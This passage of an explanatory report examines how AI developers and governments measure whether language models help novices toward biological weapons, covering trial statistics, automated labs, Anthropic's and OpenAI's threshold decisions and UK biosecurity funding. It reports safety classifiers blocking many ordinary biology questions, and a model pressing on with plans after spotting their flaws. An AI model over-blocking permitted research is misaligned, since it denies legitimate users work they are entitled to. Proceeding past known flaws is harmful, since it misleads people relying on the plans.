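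Random assignment still makes the comparison fair on average, but wide differences between people make it less precise. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups whose scores have a standard deviation s, a trial needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × (s ÷ d)²

people in each group. If experts' scores varied twice as much as novices', organisers would need four times as many people to detect the same gain. A trial with 100 experts, 50 in each group, would reliably detect only gains of more than about half a standard deviation. Organisers could have each expert work both with and without a model, which would need fewer people. But anyone who used the model first might remember its advice when working without it.

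Choosing a task is also difficult. If 80% of experts can complete a task unaided, even a perfect model can only raise the success rate from 80% to 100%, a relative increase of a quarter. A useful trial therefore needs harder tasks, but these take longer and, in this field, may also be closer to something dangerous.

Because there are no such trials with experts, the results for novices are a poor basis for estimating experts' uplift. AI probably adds more absolute risk per expert than per novice, because experts start with a better chance of success. It is much less certain that AI also multiplies experts' risk by a larger factor.

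### Can trials keep up with the models?

Active Site's participants finished work on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, when the models were at least six months old. The participants also had little time with the newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, which became available only in the last week of the trial. The result therefore probably understates the help current models give, though nobody knows by how much.

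Even a faster trial would take too long for most releases, so Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, while developers continue to run quick written tests on every model. The trials would show how well the written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. If a trial revealed a serious problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released.

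Righetti acknowledges that that plan fails when a developer can't withdraw the model, or when even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can keep copies.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti argues that money is less of an obstacle than it looks. He estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million, and he thinks companies could pool their contributions or government institutes could run the trials. He sees the main shortage as people who can organise them, though experienced teams could work faster than the first one did.

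He also says that adding another model is straightforward once organisers have recruited participants. That is true of the practical arrangements, but giving each model its own group makes the groups smaller and effects harder to detect. If Active Site had divided its 153 participants equally among three models and a control group, each group would have had about 38 people, and effects were already hard to detect with groups twice that size. Letting people choose among models, as Active Site did, avoids this problem, but the result can't show which model helped.

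Regular trials would be most useful if they let evaluators predict laboratory results from written scores. That will take several trials with models of different abilities, and Active Site's trial provides only one point of comparison. Until there are more, nobody can say how much a ten-point rise on a written test should change an estimate of uplift.

### What changes when a robot does the work?

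In every trial so far, participants did most of the work by hand. If machines did this work, a lack of manual skill would matter less and a model's advice might matter more. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still described the gap between what AI can compute and what happens in a physical laboratory as a significant constraint. Two studies that OpenAI ran with outside companies show where people were still needed.

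In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard method for assembling and copying DNA. The model proposed several changes at a time, scientists tried them and uploaded the data, and the model proposed more. From the same amount of starting material, the final version produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original. Most of the gain came from one simple change in handling. The scientists gave the model no ideas of their own, but they did all the physical work in the main experiments.

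OpenAI also retested the eight most promising methods, each of which had been measured only once, and many showed smaller effects. This is common when people pick the best of many noisy results, because some of them looked good by chance. A novice who trusted a single good result could build the next stage on a method that doesn't work reliably.

OpenAI's partners also built a robot that carried out written laboratory instructions, and compared it with scientists on one of the improved methods. The scientists got 2.39 times as much from the improved method as from the standard one, while the robot got 2.13 times as much. But the robot's absolute output was only about a tenth of the scientists'. An evaluator who compared only the ratios would rate the robot nearly as highly as the scientists, although a project that needed a certain amount of material might still fail if it relied on the robot.

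The second study used far more automation. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* described connecting GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the model designed mixtures for making a harmless test protein, and the robots tested them and returned the results to the model. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 mixtures and a cost 40% below the best earlier result. The technical paper, Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, gives a lower total of 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds.

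Software checked each design before the robots ran it, to exclude what OpenAI calls "paper experiments", designs that look plausible in text but that the equipment can't carry out. Graders of a written plan have to catch such errors by reading.

People still did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. When GPT-5 detected that repeated tests of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, the staff tested the ingredients by hand and reformulated some of them, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They also bought extra ingredients that the model suggested and improved two of the main biological inputs themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that practical details of the work still "need experienced operators".

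People had also chosen the problem and set the limits of the search, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz (2026) in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the record it was trying to beat. The staff introduced their improved inputs at the same time, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

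Neither study measured uplift, because neither had a control group of scientists trying to improve the same method without GPT-5. Both gave the model a narrow goal and a quick, reliable measure of success, whereas Active Site's novices had to work out what to try and whether it had gone wrong. The studies are good evidence that a model can learn from experiments others carry out, but much weaker evidence that it could guide a novice through a project.

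A trial based on manual work probably understates the chance of success for someone with access to an automated laboratory. It may also understate uplift, because people could benefit from a model's advice without carrying it out by hand. The size of this bias depends on how much skilled help the laboratory still needs and whether its operators check what customers ask for. Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives novices an automated laboratory and compares those who have a model with those who don't.

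## How have developers and governments used these results?

A company has to choose a new model's safeguards before anyone can run a large laboratory trial, so it relies mostly on written tests. Anthropic has documented several of these decisions in detail.

### Ruling danger in and ruling it out

In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model is below a danger threshold, from "rule-in" tests, where a high score shows that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to run and usually involve human trials.

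A high score on a rule-out test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, only that this test can't clear it. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 95 dangerous and 540 harmless ones, and clear 5 dangerous and 360 harmless ones. Then

chance that a flagged model is dangerous = 95 ÷ 635 ≈ 15%,

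chance that a cleared model is dangerous = 5 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.4%.

With these invented numbers, a low score is strong reassurance, but a high score raises the estimate only from 10% to 15%.

A low score is reassuring only if the test flags nearly every dangerous model. A test of plans may miss some because it doesn't measure how well a model helps with failed experiments. A dangerous model might also score low because the evaluators gave it too little time or asked it poor questions.

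Anthropic's safety policy puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, so inconclusive tests lead to stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company must strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

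In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and Claude Sonnet 4 with the weaker level 2. A model reaches the level 3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. The level 3 protections included classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous content, and tighter security around the model's weights.

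| Test | Anthropic's limits | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions on which the model beat experts | More than 80% of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
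| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

No single limit explains why Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 got different protections. Both beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released at level 2. Sonnet 4's scores on the long virology tasks were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Opus 4 did better on those tasks and in the planning trial. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned both models over three days, thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, but that Sonnet 4 had improved too little to matter. They said both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

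The virology scores probably overstate what a novice would get from the models, because Anthropic counted the best of five attempts. If a model had a 22.5% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five would be

1 − 0.775⁵ ≈ 72%,

which matches Opus 4's score on the second task. A novice who couldn't tell the good answer from the four bad ones would benefit much less. Anthropic made this point itself about a different set of biology questions, for which it preferred the average score to the best one. The improvement on the virology tasks also came mainly from design work on a computer and not from better laboratory instructions.

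None of these tests covered execution. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It said it didn't know how much hands-on skill mattered, or how uplift in a test translated into real-world uplift. To be cautious, it applied a similar uplift limit anyway, so in effect it did not count on the barriers to execution to keep the risk down.

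Anthropic had one small hands-on result, from a 2024 trial in which eight people tried basic laboratory work, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which it took as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a bottleneck than many people think. If so, the absolute risk is higher than those people assume, but the result is not evidence that Claude adds to it.

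Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, only that it could not rule this out. It said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision to apply them. The tests do support Anthropic's claim that it could not rule out the need for the protections, but they would not support a stronger claim that Opus 4 enabled novices to build a weapon.

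OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. Google also strengthened its safeguards that year, and Hindustan Times reports that all three companies were no longer confident they could rule out their models giving this kind of help to people with little scientific training.

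### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's 2026 system cards define two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. It crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

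The June 2026 card covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold for known weapons, but treated it as having done so "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", because experts had rated the model highly and the company had been unable to rule out danger from weaker models. Anthropic was now assuming danger from the start, whereas in 2025 it had treated the failure to rule out danger as a reason for a special precaution. Trials in which people attempted laboratory work with the model might have provided evidence to the contrary, but Anthropic listed none among its evaluations.

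Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this conclusion "much less clear and obvious" than with earlier models. The strongest evidence that it might have crossed the threshold came from the harmless crop-disease exercise, in which two teams without a plant specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the teams' strategies would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. The two-person teams took 16 hours, which is about 36 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. But no team worked without the model, so the comparison depends on the graders' estimate, which covers only the time to write a strategy and not the time to test it on a plant.

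The evidence of Mythos 5's limits was mostly about its judgement. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes went ahead with plans after detecting flaws in them. In a separate exercise on chemical weapons, participants produced plans that were plausible on paper, but the model could not overcome the problems of larger-scale production.

Anthropic gave the gap between planning and execution more weight here than it had with Opus 4. It noted that AI systems often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, which is a fair reason to discount high scores. It also counted as a limitation that nobody could validate the model's biological designs before launch. That is a weaker reason to think the model falls short, since untested designs may work, and it should make the estimate less certain rather than lower.

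Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but it still added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research. In Anthropic's own apps, questions that trigger these classifiers go to a less capable Claude Opus model. Vetted researchers can get access to the full capabilities.

Anthropic has since treated other models as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones. It reached this judgment for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and, "with some uncertainty", for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

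The outside reviewers at MCNAIR agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but they thought the evidence was limited. The judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If they are right, the model's score is weaker evidence against danger than it looks.

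### Is precaution worth its cost?

Supporters of early safeguards argue that good evidence will always arrive late. Active Site has planned a follow-up to its laboratory trial, but Hindustan Times expects models to have improved again by the time its results are published. Safeguards also take time to build, which is why Anthropic started work on its level 3 protections before it had a model that might need them. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told Hindustan Times that nobody knows how fast AI will advance in biology or who will try to exploit it first, but that there is still time to build defences.

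Righetti adds that people should not dismiss the fact that some novices in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks. This point concerns absolute risk, since slightly more novices completed them without a model than with one.

Joe Torres of Active Site thinks the same trial's results should reduce concern about people with no scientific background. Graders' comments on Anthropic's planning exercises give some support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't tell good advice from bad. One grader wrote that Mythos Preview had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure".

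Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5's classifiers blocked many ordinary biology questions at launch, until an update in August cut the false blocks by about 85%. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of restricted questions "(sometimes comically) broad", although he considered Fable 5 the best model available. Anthropic had chosen to make the classifiers thorough first and more precise later so it could release the model sooner.

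People can agree about the test results and still disagree about the safeguards. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, L the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L.

In the invented example above, p was 15% for a flagged model and 1.4% for a cleared one. If L is 20 times C, safeguards are worth having when p is above 5%, so a developer should apply them to the flagged model but not the cleared one. If L is 1,000 times C, the cut-off is 0.1% and both models need them. If L is only five times C, the cut-off is 20% and neither does. The test result changes the decision only in the first case. Someone who fears a pandemic and someone who worries about delayed medicines may therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same system card.

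The case for precaution is strongest for narrow safeguards against known weapons. Few legitimate users need the content these safeguards block, and a trial that could not rule out a doubling of novices' success is a poor reason to remove them. The case is weaker for broad limits on advanced biology, because these affect the researchers who could do the most good with a model, and the evidence of danger comes from written work and expert opinion. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience thinks that people with advanced biology degrees might get more help from models than novices do. If she is right, broad limits are easier to justify, but a trial with experts would be needed to confirm this.

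A precaution also needs a condition for lifting it, or people will be able to justify any restriction indefinitely by saying "we can't rule it out." Developers could say in advance which trial result would persuade them to relax a safeguard.

### What have governments done?

Government-backed assessments are similarly cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, but that it is difficult to judge how far practical barriers still hold attackers back. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for advanced laboratory work, according to Hindustan Times, though this finding is evidence only about written instructions.

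The article argues that filling the remaining gaps will probably take government involvement and international coordination. For example, no published trial has tested whether AI could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon.

Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* says the lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development and testing of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. Its published remit does not include testing how much AI models help attackers. The government will provide £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly in computing and access to their models.

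Hindustan Times reports that the lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The lab's mission includes understanding and preventing threats, so it could take up such testing later. Up to two-thirds of its announced support would come from companies whose models it might then have to judge.

The AI Security Institute remains responsible for evaluating models for now and will receive an extra £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. Reid (2026), in the Bloomberg report *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, describes the institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the newest models.

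Unlike safeguards tied to a capability threshold, faster detection, better vaccines and DNA order screening would reduce the chance of an attack or the harm from one whether or not the attacker used AI. Governments can therefore justify these measures without first determining how much a model helps an attacker.

### What can each result support?

| Type of result | What it licenses one to say | What it does not |
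|---|---|---|
| Low score on a written test, after a serious effort to get the best from the model | The model is unlikely to give much help with the skill tested | The model can't help with other parts of a project |
| High score on a written test | This test can't rule out danger | A novice could use the model's knowledge |
| Better plans with a model than without | The model improves written plans for people like the participants | It raises their chance of success by the same ratio |
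| No significant difference between plans | Effects outside the confidence interval are unlikely | The model makes no difference, or can't help during execution |
| Fatal errors in every plan | None of the plans would have worked as written | The participants could not have corrected them later |
| Experts' opinions after questioning a model | The model seems useful in some areas and unreliable in others | People do better with it than with the internet |
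| Novices succeed at laboratory work without a model | The skills tested are less of a barrier than some people assume | A model adds to the risk |
| Greater success at harmless laboratory work with a model | The model helps these users with this work | It helps equally with harmful work |
| No significant difference in a laboratory trial | Effects outside the interval are unlikely for these models, users and tasks | Newer models, practised users or experts would show no uplift |
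| A developer "cannot rule out" danger | The developer lacks enough evidence to call the model safe | The model is dangerous |
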